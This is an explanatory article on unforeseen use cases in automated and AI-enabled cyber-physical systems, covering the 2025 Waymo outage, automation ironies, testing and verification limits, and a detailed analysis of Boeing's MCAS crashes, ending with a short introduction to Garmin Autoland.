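# Unforeseen use cases of AI-enabled cyber-physical systems and their effect on operational safety

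## What an unforeseen use case is and how one arises

A cyber-physical system is a machine in which software reads sensors and moves or changes something physical, usually in a continuous loop. Examples include aircraft autopilots, factory robots, driverless cars and insulin pumps that adjust their own dose. Engineers specify and test these machines for a range of situations before release. In service, people, software and surroundings sometimes combine to create a situation outside that range, and the machine can then do harm even though each of its parts works as specified.

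A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 created an unforeseen use case for Waymo's driverless taxis. The outage affected 130,000 customers at its height, and some of the taxis stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). The cars had a rule to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. They could also request confirmation before proceeding, a precaution from the early days of the service. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion. The same procedure had worked in smaller outages. Stanford CIS, the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School,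 pointed out in a commentary that some of the taxis were blocking others, and that such a blockage is hard to clear if the operator treats each car as independent. Waymo's driving software contains learned components, but people wrote the confirmation rule, and the company's account mentions no broken part.

### Terms and borderlines

The plant is the physical thing being controlled, such as an aircraft, a robot arm or a patient's blood glucose. An AI component gets its behaviour from training data or keeps adapting in operation, whereas conventional automation follows rules that engineers wrote in advance. Several of the best-documented accidents involve only conventional automation. A use case consists of a starting state, a sequence of human actions and a set of surrounding conditions. The design envelope is the set of use cases for which the designers specified, analysed or tested the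 machine's behaviour. An unforeseen use case is one that occurs in service but lies outside the design envelope.

Many authors use the term "unknown unknowns" instead, but with different meanings. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), a paper on robots and other embodied AI in critical infrastructure, reserves the term for risks that people cannot imagine. Ngabonziza, Banerjee and Gupta (2026), in *Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security*, apply it to any use that the system's designers did not design for. Their example, a diabetic patient who eats without announcing the meal to the insulin pump, is easy to imagine. The wider sense, a scenario absent from design and testing, is more useful here because designers can leave out quite ordinary events.

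Operational safety concerns whether the system, as people use it, still behaves in the way its assessors judged safe before release. Lamrani's (2020) doctoral dissertation, *Operational Safety Verification of AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes it as assurance that the system behaves in the field as designed. That description misses cases where a machine behaves exactly as designed but still hurts someone in a situation its assessors never judged.

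An unforeseen use case differs from a component fault, an attack and an accepted risk. In a component fault, a part doesn't meet its own specification, for example because a sensor breaks or a program contains a coding error. In an attack, somebody manipulates the machine on purpose, for instance by feeding false readings to an insulin pump over its wireless link. An accepted risk is one that the designers found, weighed and left in place. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) distinguishes risk, where the probability distribution of outcomes is known and an expected cost can be calculated, from epistemic uncertainty, where the distribution is wholly or partly unknown for lack of knowledge. Unlike an accepted risk, an unforeseen use case falls under uncertainty, because nobody had written it down and so nobody gave it a probability.

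These categories partly overlap. Lamrani's glossary includes "systematic faults", which cover mistakes made in writing the specification, so an investigator could later classify a missing use case as one. A fault can also create an unforeseen use case by putting people and software into a combination that nobody analysed. In August 2005, a Malaysian Boeing 777 with only conventional automation was flying north-west of Perth with an accelerometer that the system had already identified as faulty. A software anomaly let the bad readings through to the flight computer and the autopilot, the aircraft pitched out of its normal flight path, and the crew's documentation gave no specific steps for assessing or responding to the upset. A 2013 report by a joint working group of the aviation industry and the FAA, the US aviation regulator, lists the case among the rare malfunctions that pilots had to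 handle from general knowledge because no checklist existed. The broken accelerometer was an ordinary fault, but the resulting situation in the cockpit was unforeseen.

### How software, operator and plant act on one another

An insulin pump with automatic control makes the interaction easy to follow because its loop is short. A glucose sensor under the skin sends a reading every five minutes. In a simple rule-based version that Lamrani describes, the software delivers insulin at a low steady rate for readings up to 120 milligrams per decilitre, at a rate computed from the reading between 120 and 180, and at a fixed high rate from 180 upwards. Other controllers predict the glucose level half an hour ahead and set the dose from that prediction. Both kinds of software rely on the reading and on a model of the plant, which is a set of assumptions about how insulin lowers glucose in the body.

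The pump then delivers the dose, and the body responds to it as well as to food and exercise. The patient sees a number on a screen and has some idea of what the pump will do next. That idea is a model of the software, and the patient relies on it when deciding to eat, announce a meal, go for a run or override the dose. Each of these actions changes the plant. Five minutes later the sensor reports the effect to the software, usually without the reason for it.

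Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, draws on the engineer Nancy Leveson to describe what a controller needs to control a process safely. The controller needs a goal that includes the safety constraints, the power to affect the process, a way to observe its state, and a model of the process. A human controller also needs a model of the automation. Leveson argues that accidents often occur when the controller's model does not match the process, and Dobbe applies this argument to AI. The controller then takes an unsafe action, omits a necessary one, acts at the wrong moment, or continues for too long or too short a time. This can happen even when every component works, which is why Leveson holds that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety.

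The mismatch can start when the software acts on a false premise. In May 2016 a Tesla using its "Autopilot" driver-assistance system drove into a lorry crossing a Florida highway, and its driver died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, found that the system was not designed to identify a lorry crossing the car's path and could not do so, and that the design let the driver disengage from driving for long periods, contrary to the manufacturer's guidance. The software was controlling the car with no representation of the lorry, while the driver was relying on it as though it had one. This type of image recognition is learned, but a conventional controller acting on a wrong sensor reading fails in the same way.

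People also move the system out of its envelope by adapting to it. The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, whose work Dobbe summarises, found that operators typically have rational grounds for departing from the written procedure, because they are short of time or have learned from experience something that the designer did not know. The procedure they follow then differs from the one the designers analysed. Departures from plan are normal. Trained observers sat in on 9,155 airline flights, and the data they supplied to the FAA working group showed that only one flight in ten ended as the crew had originally planned it and entered it into the flight management computer. Product law calls some departures reasonably foreseeable misuse, because a maker could have predicted them from ordinary human behaviour, but even these can be missing from the envelope. The automotive standard ISO 21448 classes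 scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous.

Sometimes an unforeseen use case arises because the plant, the physical system being controlled, changes. *Personalized Model-Based Design of Human Centric AI enabled CPS* (Ngabonziza, Banerjee and Gupta, 2026) describes a patient who eats, takes the dose that the insulin pump's calculator prescribes for the meal, and then immediately exercises hard. Exercise sharply raises the body's sensitivity to insulin, which is a coefficient in the equations that relate insulin to glucose. The dose was right for the patient's sensitivity before the exercise, but it is now too large, and glucose can fall to a dangerous level even though the patient followed the instructions and the pump delivered the prescribed amount.

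A learned component adds a route of its own, because it returns an output even for inputs unlike anything in its training data. Varshney and Alemzadeh explain why from the way training works. Training looks for a function h that keeps the average error on m examples small:

R(h) = (1/m) × Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an input, yᵢ the correct answer for it, and L the penalty for the difference. A region of inputs with no examples adds no term to the sum. Two functions can therefore reach the same score but give opposite outputs in that region, and which one training produces depends on the "inductive bias", the built-in preferences of the chosen family of functions. The component's confidence is a poor warning sign because classifiers are usually least confident near the boundary between two classes, and where there were no data, the position of that boundary also depends on this bias. If someone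 thinks of a case that the designers left out, an engineer can read a conventional rule and work out what it will do, but this is difficult with a large learned model.

### What automation leaves to people

When a machine leaves its operating envelope, the usual plan is for a person to step in. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why this plan is weaker than it looks. The paper discusses conventional automation in chemical plants and other process industries, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge defines an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is the opposite of what one would expect. A designer who considers the operator unreliable automates whatever can be automated, and leaves the operator the tasks that the designer could not think how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and they include handling emergencies.

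The operator is also worse prepared for them than before. Manual skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a screen may have only a beginner's skill when a fault demands more than usual. Operators also lose track of the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who must take over in seconds has no time for this. Watching more carefully is not enough to solve the problem, because vigilance experiments going back to 1950 had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. The automation may also hide a growing fault by correcting for it, which keeps the readings normal until the controller can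 no longer compensate.

Training helps less with unforeseen cases than with rare ones. An instructor can rehearse an unlikely event in a simulator, but as Bainbridge wrote, "Unknown faults cannot be simulated." She concluded that operators should learn general strategies, and that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need intervention, may require the largest investment in training. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend her idea of irony to the remedies, arguing that training, procedures and design can each worsen the problem they are meant to reduce.

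The limits she described are limits of people, so they should also apply when machines have learned components. The death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 suggests that they do. A self-driving Uber test car classified the woman crossing the road as an unknown object, then a car, then a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. The test driver, whose task was to take over in unforeseen and risky conditions, was looking at her phone. The NTSB named the driver's conduct as the probable cause, but it also faulted Uber for not adequately addressing the complacency that automation causes in operators.

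Mode confusion is a more specific problem. A mode is a setting that determines what the automation does with a given command, and an airliner's autopilot has many. AeroSafety World (2008) distinguishes a crew that believes the autopilot is in one mode when it is in another from a crew that does not fully understand what the current mode does. The 2004 crash of a Pinnacle Airlines regional jet illustrates the second case. The pilots climbed in vertical speed mode, in which the autopilot holds the chosen rate of climb and lets airspeed fall if the engines cannot sustain it, and they reached 41,000 feet with critically little energy. The FAA working group found mode selection errors in 27% of the 26 accidents it reviewed, and pilots out of the control loop in more than half. It chose those accidents because they involved flight path management, so the percentages do not describe aviation accidents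 in general.

Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, used simulator studies, pilot surveys and incident reports to examine how such confusion develops. They found that surprises were most likely when the automation acts without an immediately preceding command, the user's mental model of it has gaps, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. An autopilot, for example, may change modes by itself because of an earlier input or a sensed condition. Crews usually noticed the discrepancy from the aircraft's behavior, such as flying past the point where it should have begun descending, and seldom from the displays. By then it can be too late to recover. Designers told of these episodes tended to answer that the system had "performed as designed". Often it had, but the design may never have covered that crew, with that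 training, in that situation.

Designers and operators have different mental models of a system. The designer reasons about the system as specified, while the operator reasons from training, manuals and daily experience with one particular machine, which may have drifted from the specification. Lamrani describes the danger as a dissonance between what the system is designed to do, what the operator thinks it is doing and what it is actually doing. For AI, Dobbe recommends comparing and updating these mental models periodically, and including other people affected by the system, who form models of it too. This is laborious but well defined for an autopilot, because its modes have names and can be listed in a manual. The advice is also sound for learned components but considerably harder to follow, because they have no comparable list of modes and, if they keep adapting in service, the operator's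 past experience may no longer describe them.

Operators can be a weak point, but they also reduce risk. The FAA working group's first finding was that pilots do this all the time and that the aviation system depends on it. Observers who audited normal flights found that equipment malfunctions were a threat in 20% of them, and nearly all of the affected flights ended without harm. People are often the only part of a system that can handle a case nobody specified. Their capacity to do so is limited, however, and a few thousand dark traffic signals in San Francisco exceeded it.

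### Why tests and proofs leave gaps

It is hard to bring every use case inside the envelope through testing, because each added condition or step multiplies the number of cases. Suppose that ten yes/no conditions matter to a machine, such as whether the floor is wet, the sensor is dirty or a second person is present, and that the user can take any of five actions at each of six steps. The conditions combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways and the actions in 5⁶ = 15,625 sequences, which gives 1,024 × 15,625 = 16 million use cases. At one test a minute, day and night, testing them all would take about 30 years. An eleventh condition would double that, and a seventh step would multiply it by five. Airliner manufacturers already face this problem, and the FAA working group heard that they can no longer easily test all combinations of failures because avionics that used to be separate units now form one integrated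 system.

Running a thousand simulators in parallel at the same speed would cut the time for the 16 million cases to eleven days, and search methods can direct the simulators towards the dangerous cases first. But the 16 million cases cover only the ten conditions and five actions that somebody has listed. If the length of the queue for human confirmation is not among those conditions, none of the tests varies it. A test also needs a reference for correct behaviour, which engineers call an oracle, and there may not be one for a situation outside the specification. Lamrani repeats the old rule that testing can prove that errors exist but never that there are none.

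Mathematical verification can cover infinitely many use cases in a single calculation. The analyst writes the controller and the plant as equations, chooses a range of starting conditions, and computes the reach set, which contains every state the system could reach from them. For the insulin pump, the analyst then checks whether the reach set overlaps the unsafe regions, where glucose is too low or too high. The exact reach set generally can't be computed, however, so the methods enclose it in a larger, simpler shape. If that shape doesn't overlap the unsafe regions, every case in the range is safe, but if it does, the analyst can't tell whether the system could actually reach an unsafe state or whether the overlap comes only from the approximation.

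Ngabonziza and colleagues point out that designers usually respond by making these uncertain cases improbable, which is less reassuring for a device people wear for years. For example, a pump that acts every five minutes completes about 1.05 million cycles in ten years. If each cycle carried an independent one-in-a-million chance of entering an unsafe uncertain case, the chance of at least one over the ten years would be about 65%.

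An approximation that encloses the entire exact set can produce false alarms, but it does not miss anything the equations allow, so their concern that approximation lets real dangers slip through does not apply to methods that guarantee such an enclosure. A more serious problem is that the equations can leave out real behaviour. Lamrani notes that the glucose models behind artificial pancreas systems do not capture all the variation in human behaviour, mental state and physical activity. If a model holds insulin sensitivity constant, a proof based on it covers every starting glucose level in the chosen range but not a patient who exercises after lunch. Learned components make the equations harder to write, and in 2020 Lamrani listed the verification of large neural-network controllers as an open problem.

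## Boeing's MCAS: a flight control function acting on a false sensor reading

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a function in the flight control software of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, was conventional automation with no learned component. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor wrongly indicated that the aircraft was close to a stall. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

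Researchers on automated and AI-enabled machines use MCAS as a model case because every machine controlled jointly by a person and software must have some way to settle whose command prevails when they disagree. Curran, Kennings and Shin (2024) chose it for this reason in *Analysis and Prevention of MCAS-Induced Crashes*. Boeing built two versions of MCAS that handle this disagreement differently, so researchers can compare them on the same aircraft. The same conflict can arise with learned controllers, but they are harder to analyze than MCAS, which followed a handful of rules set out in the accident reports.

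### Why Boeing added the function

An aircraft's angle of attack is the angle at which its wings meet the oncoming air. Lift increases with this angle up to a point, beyond which it drops sharply and the aircraft stalls. On the 737, a vane on each side of the nose measures the angle. Pilots raise or lower the nose with the control column, which moves hinged surfaces on the tail called elevators. The elevators are attached to the horizontal stabiliser, a larger surface that can also pivot. Pilots trim the aircraft by setting the stabiliser so that the nose stays where they want it without steady pressure on the column. If the stabiliser is far enough out of position, the elevators cannot compensate.

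Boeing's tests showed that the MAX's larger engine fans and redesigned engine housings tended to pitch the nose up at high angles of attack. US rules do not allow the control column to become easier to pull as the aircraft approaches a stall. To comply, Boeing changed the aerodynamics and added MCAS, which moves the stabiliser to push the nose down at high angles of attack. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian transport safety committee's final report on the Lion Air crash, is the most detailed official account. It also attributes MCAS to Boeing's aim of making the MAX handle so much like the previous 737 that pilots would need no simulator training.

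### The control logic

As Boeing first delivered it, MCAS worked in five steps:

1. It was available only while the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps fully retracted.
2. One of the aircraft's two flight control computers read the angle of attack from the vane on its own side. The other vane played no part. The active computer was the left one after power-up and then alternated from flight to flight.
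3. If the reading exceeded a threshold that varied with Mach number (speed relative to the speed of sound), the software moved the stabiliser nose-down by an amount that depended on the reading and the speed.
4. Once the reading fell below a reset threshold, the software moved the stabiliser back.
5. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement at any time with the electric trim switches on their control wheels. This also reset the function, and if the reading was still high five seconds later, the software gave another nose-down command.

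According to KNKT, the reset logic in the fifth step was based on the assumption that pilots who touched the trim switches would keep trimming until the aircraft was fully back in balance. A shorter press left the stabiliser partly out of position, and MCAS started again from there.

On earlier 737s, pulling the control column back interrupts any electric trim that is pushing the nose down. Boeing also disabled this protection whenever MCAS was active, because MCAS had to trim the nose down while the pilot was pulling. Pulling back, a pilot's first instinct, therefore no longer stopped the stabiliser.

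The original design allowed MCAS to move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after flight tests showed that more movement was necessary at low speed, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at low Mach numbers, falling to 0.65 degrees at high ones. Curran and colleagues write that Boeing failed to notify the FAA of the change. According to the Indonesian findings, however, Boeing briefed the FAA's flight test staff and updated one system description, but did not update the stabiliser's safety assessment, so the FAA's flight control specialists may not have known.

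### Repeated activations against partial corrections

Partial corrections fail quickly, as the official figures show. MCAS moves the stabiliser 0.81 degrees in three seconds, or 0.27 degrees per second. At that rate, it took 2.2 seconds to reach the original limit of 0.6 degrees and 9.3 seconds to reach the revised limit of 2.5 degrees. This is consistent with the flight recorder data, in which the first automatic input lasted ten seconds on the Lion Air flight and nine on the Ethiopian one.

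The stabiliser has a total range of 17.1 degrees. A cockpit indicator shows its position in units of one degree, with 0 at full nose-down. The Lion Air captain kept control by holding the trim above 5 units. Suppose the stabiliser starts at 5 units, every activation runs to the full 2.5 degrees, and the pilot restores c degrees after each one. The position after activation number k is then

s(k) = 5 − 2.5k + c(k − 1)

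until the stabiliser reaches its stop at 0.

| Restored after each activation | After 1st | After 2nd | After 3rd | After 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5° | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5° | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2.0° | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 2.5° | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Flight 610 began its final rapid descent with the stabilizer trim at about 1.5 units. A pilot who restores 80% of each MCAS movement would reach that setting on the third activation. If the pilot's trim were as fast as MCAS's, the three activations, two corrections and two five-second pauses would take about 53 seconds. A pilot who restores 2.4 of the 2.5 degrees would reach 1.5 units on the eleventh activation. These are worst cases, because the real movements were smaller at higher speed and the pilots often cut an activation short.

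Two details made MCAS harder to counteract. With the flaps retracted, the pilots' electric trim ran at the lower of its two speeds while MCAS used a higher one, so holding the switch for as long as MCAS had run would undo only part of its movement. And because the pilots' own trimming reset MCAS, a brief press could be worse than none. A crew that held the column and never touched the switches would have faced a single activation for as long as the false reading lasted. KNKT lists this as one of three ways out of the situation. The other two were to trim all the way back each time, or to cut power to the trim motor with a pair of switches between the pilots and then turn the trim wheel by hand. Nobody had told the pilots that MCAS existed, so they could not use knowledge of how it worked to choose among the three. Boeing had proposed in 2016 to leave it out of the flight manual, arguing that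 it ran in the background and needed no new procedure, and the FAA had accepted this.

### What the safety assessment took for granted

Before certification, Boeing had to classify how severe the effects would be if MCAS activated when it should not. The class determines how much further analysis the manufacturer must do. Both official reports give the class as "major" for the normal flight envelope, where the allowed probability was one in 100,000 per flight hour. Both accident flights were in this envelope. KNKT adds that the class was "hazardous", one level higher, only in the wider operational envelope, for which Boeing's test case was a tightening turn. Curran and colleagues instead report that the FAA designated MCAS a "hazardous failure" system, with an allowed probability below one in ten million per flight hour.

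Because of the lower class, Boeing did not have to carry out a fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the failures that could cause it, or a failure modes and effects analysis, which works forwards from each failure. KNKT argues that the second analysis would have revealed the dependence on a single vane. It also uses the MAX's record to estimate that the vane fails once in a million sensor-hours, ten times the rate allowed for a hazardous condition. That estimate rests on a single event, which is weak evidence for a rate. KNKT's report also gives the older record for all 737s, which is 25 false or genuine stall warnings, mostly from angle-of-attack failures, in more than 240 million flight hours, or about one in ten million. Those figures suggest that a bad vane was almost as rare as the stricter class requires, and that the larger error was misjudging how much harm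 one would cause.

That judgement depended on assumptions about how pilots would respond. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a set of recommendations the US investigators issued in September 2019, lists four assumptions that Boeing used for all its models and that were consistent with FAA guidance. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unintended input and could counter it with normal control movements, that doing so would take no exceptional skill or strength, that they would immediately trim away any heavy force on the column, and that they would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised. Following guidance, Boeing also assumed that a crew would respond to a change in flight condition within three seconds.

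Boeing's pilots tested the failure in an engineering simulator. The engineers moved the stabiliser at the rate and for the time that MCAS would have moved it, but did not simulate the false angle-of-attack reading that caused the failure. On the 737, such a reading also sets off the stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, and makes the airspeed and altitude displays on the two sides show different values. In the simulator, the pilots saw the trim wheel move without the stall warning or the conflicting displays.

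KNKT's account of the 2016 change is inconsistent. KNKT writes in its factual section that Boeing evaluated the full low-speed authority of 2.5 degrees in the simulator and rated it "minor", but in its analysis that the simulator never moved the stabiliser that far. The report is clearer that Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than one, because they assumed that the pilots would trim each one out. Because of that assumption, Boeing did not test the repeated activations that later destroyed two aircraft.

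### Three flights

On 28 October 2018, an engineer in Denpasar, on Bali, replaced an angle-of-attack vane on the Lion Air aircraft to fix an earlier fault. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS acted on that reading. KNKT traced the error to a probable miscalibration at a repair shop in the United States and could not establish that the test after installation had been successful. A cockpit alert that the vanes disagreed would have helped, and Boeing had intended every MAX to have one. By mistake, the software showed the alert only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display, which about 20% of airlines, not including Lion Air, had bought. Boeing discovered this in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety, and scheduled a correction for 2020.

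That evening another crew flew the aircraft from Denpasar to Jakarta and survived. The stick shaker started at take-off and continued for the whole flight. The captain found that his instruments were wrong and gave control to the first officer. An off-duty pilot travelling with them warned that the aircraft was diving. After the automatic trim had moved several times by itself, the captain treated it as a runaway stabiliser, a failure in which the trim motor will not stop, and used the cutout switches to turn off the motor. When he turned it back on, the problem returned almost at once. He turned it off again, and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. None of the three checklists they had used included an instruction to land at the nearest suitable airport, so they continued to Jakarta. The captain reported the disagreeing instruments and a warning light, but not the stick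 shaker or his use of the cutout switches.

Lion Air 610 took off the next morning with the same vane and a different crew. The stick shaker began as the aircraft lifted off, and the airspeed and altitude warnings followed. The captain asked for the unreliable-airspeed procedure, and the first officer announced three minutes and forty seconds later that he had found the page. MCAS activated when the crew retracted the flaps, stopped for almost two minutes when they extended them again, and resumed after the next retraction. From then on the recorder shows at least 26 automatic nose-down commands in under seven minutes, and at least 34 nose-up inputs from the pilots. The captain kept the aircraft near 5,000 feet, then asked the first officer to take over but did not tell him how much trimming this required. The first officer's trim inputs were too short. The pull on the column reached 103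 pounds, against a regulatory limit of 75 for short efforts with two hands, and the aircraft hit the sea a minute after he took control.

Whether the pilots met the three-second assumption depends on what counts as a response. Boeing's assessment depended on pilots countering the stabiliser's movement with the column, trimming, and diagnosing the fault. At the first activation the Lion Air captain pulled the column back in less than two seconds, but MCAS kept moving the stabiliser for ten seconds before he used the trim switch. At the second activation he took eight seconds to trim. The previous evening's crew also reacted within two or three seconds, but then needed three minutes and forty seconds and 12 activations to understand the problem. The pilots countered the movement, which they felt through the column, about as quickly as the guidance expected, but they were much slower to trim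 and slower still to diagnose the fault.

On the Ethiopian flight of 10 March 2019, the left vane's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off, 59 degrees above the right one. MCAS trimmed nose-down for nine seconds, and the captain undid only part of it. He fully countered a second input, but the aircraft was still out of trim from the first. The pilots then discussed and used the cutout switches. This was the correct procedure, which a Boeing bulletin had emphasised after the Lion Air crash, but it left the stabiliser too far nose-down. According to Ethiopia's preliminary findings, as summarised by KNKT, the crew found that manual trim was not working. According to the NTSB's reading of the flight data, the switches were no longer in the cutout position about half a minute before impact. Two short nose-up inputs followed, and five seconds later MCAS activated for the last time.

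### Where the investigators disagreed

Boeing told investigators that pilots could counter an MCAS activation with the elevators alone, and that the cutout switches were available but not required. KNKT rejected this reasoning because only the switches had stopped the repeated stabiliser movements on the previous flight, which landed safely. KNKT also considered it inappropriate to expect pilots to recognise the failure as a runaway stabiliser. In the runaway they train for, the stabiliser moves continuously, but MCAS stopped by itself, could be interrupted with the trim switches, and stayed inactive for five seconds at a time. The stick shaker could also have drowned out the sound of the turning trim wheel. The captain of the previous flight did recognise the problem as a runaway, but it took him several minutes and perhaps the help of a third pilot.

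KNKT found that the two Lion Air pilots lacked a shared understanding of the situation, that the captain had not clearly divided the work between them, and that the first officer had not performed the memorised steps when asked. In its 2019 recommendations, the NTSB put more emphasis on Boeing's assessment, finding that the pilots on all three flights responded differently than Boeing had assumed.

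In their December 2022 final report on the Ethiopian crash, Ethiopia's investigators named the repeated nose-down inputs from MCAS as the most probable cause. In published comments, the NTSB agreed that MCAS belonged in the probable cause but said the report should also have stated that the crew could have recovered the aircraft by following the procedures of the time. Both positions can be factually correct, because even when recovery is possible in principle, many ordinary crews with several alarms sounding will not manage it. The safety assessment should have considered how many would, but no simulator trial with the full set of alarms had measured this.

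### The revised function in simulation

Boeing redesigned MCAS after the accidents. According to Boeing, the revised function activates only if both vanes agree, activates only once in response to an erroneous reading, and never moves the stabiliser further than the pilots can override with the column. In practice, this gives the pilots priority. Curran and colleagues argue that this is also a mistake, because always favouring either the pilots or the automation makes the favoured side a single point of failure.

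Curran and colleagues tested the argument in JSBSim, an open-source flight simulator, adding replicas of both versions of MCAS, a scripted pilot, and a module that falsifies sensor data. They injected three kinds of fault: a reading stuck at a fixed value, as might follow a bird strike; a constant offset, as on the Lion Air flight; and a gradual drift. A replay of flight 610 with a 15-degree offset closely followed the aircraft's publicly tracked altitude, although KNKT recorded an offset of 21 degrees. They then varied one quantity at a time to find the point at which the simulated aircraft could no longer recover. The main limits they report are as follows.

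| What they varied | Original MCAS | Revised MCAS | Proposed design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck reading | 17° | No failure | No failure |
| Constant offset | 13.9° | No failure | No failure |
| Duration of an 18° error | 40.5 s | No failure | No failure |
| Pilot's reaction time during an 18° error | 2.8 s | No failure | No failure |
| Nose-up pitch when the pilot causes a stall | 51.5° | 46.3° | 51.5° |
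| Pilot's reaction time in a stall at 50° pitch | 5.6 s | 3.9 s | 5.6 s |

The first four rows show that comparing the vanes solves the problem of a single bad one. These tests falsified the reading of only one vane at a time, so they do not cover two vanes that are wrong by a similar amount, for example because of the same weather.

The last two rows show the new hazard. When the scripted pilot pulls the nose up steeply and stalls the aircraft, the original MCAS keeps trimming nose-down until the angle of attack falls. The revised version moves the stabiliser once and stops, which leaves the pilot 1.7 seconds less to react. The direction of this effect follows from the logic and is credible, but its practical importance is less certain. A pitch of 50 degrees is far outside normal airline flying, and Boeing added MCAS to correct how the column feels near a stall, not to recover the aircraft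 from one.

The reaction times for sensor faults are of limited use for judging real crews. The scripted pilot corrects the stabiliser with the hand crank, which needs 18 turns per degree, at 3.5 turns per second. In the 11 seconds between simulated activations, this restores at most 3.5 × 11 / 18 = 2.1 degrees, while each MCAS activation moves the stabiliser 2.5 degrees. The aircraft therefore ends every cycle further out of trim, however fast the pilot first reacts, and the finding that a long enough fault always ends in a crash follows from these settings. The simulated aircraft was beyond recovery after the third activation, whereas the real Lion Air captain, using electric trim, countered more than 20.

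### An arbiter between pilot and software

Curran and colleagues propose a third design, SA-MCAS, in which an arbiter determines whether the software may act. The arbiter first estimates the angle of attack in two ways without reading it directly from the vanes, one using the geometry of the aircraft's motion through the air and the other using a model of its flight dynamics. If the two estimates agree within a tolerance, the arbiter compares each vane's reading with the result and discards any reading that isn't close to it. If a remaining reading indicates a stall, SA-MCAS trims nose-down, as often as necessary. If no readings remain, it does nothing.

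In the simulations, this combined the strengths of both Boeing versions, since no sensor fault caused a crash and the pilot regained the 1.7 seconds. The paper also claims that the arbiter handles errors in both vanes at once, but it derives this from the design and lists no limits for such a test.

The arbiter's two estimates share inputs, such as airspeed, so one bad input could shift both in the same direction and make them agree on a wrong value. The paper's claim that similar errors in both vanes will never go unnoticed is therefore too strong. KNKT also notes that an aircraft's behaviour in a stall at high angle of attack is hard to model in advance, so the flight dynamics model is likely to be least accurate when the arbiter matters most. In a real stall the estimates could diverge, and the arbiter would then discard good readings and leave the pilot without help. If it instead accepted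 a false reading, MCAS would activate repeatedly, as it did in 2018.

The proposal also differs from its description. The published algorithm examines only sensor data and does not account for what the pilot is doing or why. If the sensors pass the check and indicate a stall, the software acts, even against a pilot who is pulling up to clear a hillside. The design therefore gives the software fixed priority over the pilot, with a better test of its inputs. The paper adds that pilots should be able to switch SA-MCAS off, which gives them the final word, and concedes that this may seem to contradict its original motivation.

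A fixed rule has the advantage that crews can learn it, which the simulation could not measure because its pilot follows a script. An arbiter that only sometimes lets the software act gives pilots one more state to track, in an aircraft where not knowing what the automation was doing had already proved fatal. The case for giving pilots priority is therefore stronger than the recovery times suggest, provided that the aircraft indicates to them what has failed.

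The replicas are based on press reports, FAA documents and Boeing's public statements, because Boeing's code is proprietary. Researchers can use such replicas to show that a rule, as publicly described, permits a certain sequence of events, and to compare designs under identical conditions, but not to determine how many seconds a crew has in a real 737 MAX.

### Certification assumptions after the accidents

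The FAA approved the redesigned MCAS in 2020 and also required an integrity monitor to stop erroneous trim commands. These changes fixed one function on one aircraft, but the NTSB was more concerned about the method of assessment, which was still used for other designs. FAA guidance let manufacturers make assumptions about how pilots would respond but did not clearly explain how to account for several alerts at once.

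The NTSB made seven recommendations. It asked the FAA to have Boeing reassess the MAX with all the alerts that a failure would set off, and to change the design, procedures or training where real pilots might not respond as assumed. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019), the NTSB also recommended the same reassessment for most other passenger aircraft and called for "robust tools and methods" to validate such assumptions in future. It also wanted better diagnostic tools to show pilots which of many warnings mattered. KNKT separately recommended that the FAA review its assumptions about crew behaviour with other regulators, and questioned what designers may expect an average crew to know. Test pilots had demonstrated the MAX's compliance, and although they are trained to imitate an average crew, they usually know the aircraft far better.

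Part of this became law in December 2020, when the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act directed the FAA to require manufacturers that make significant changes to an existing airliner to assess the effects of failures on the whole aircraft and to use realistic pilot response times. In August 2024 the FAA also issued a rule standardising the criteria for safety assessments of flight controls and other systems. The effect of requiring realistic response times depends on which response an assessor measures, since both Lion Air crews would have passed a trial that timed only the first pull on the column.

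## Garmin Autoland: an emergency system used by pilots who could still fly

Garmin's Emergency Autoland takes control of a small aircraft whose pilot can no longer fly, picks an airport and lands there without human help. The FAA first certified it in 2020. Its first use in a real emergency came on 20 December 2025, in an aircraft with two conscious pilots who could have flown it. The landing went well, but the pilots were supervising a system certified on the premise that nobody on board could fly.

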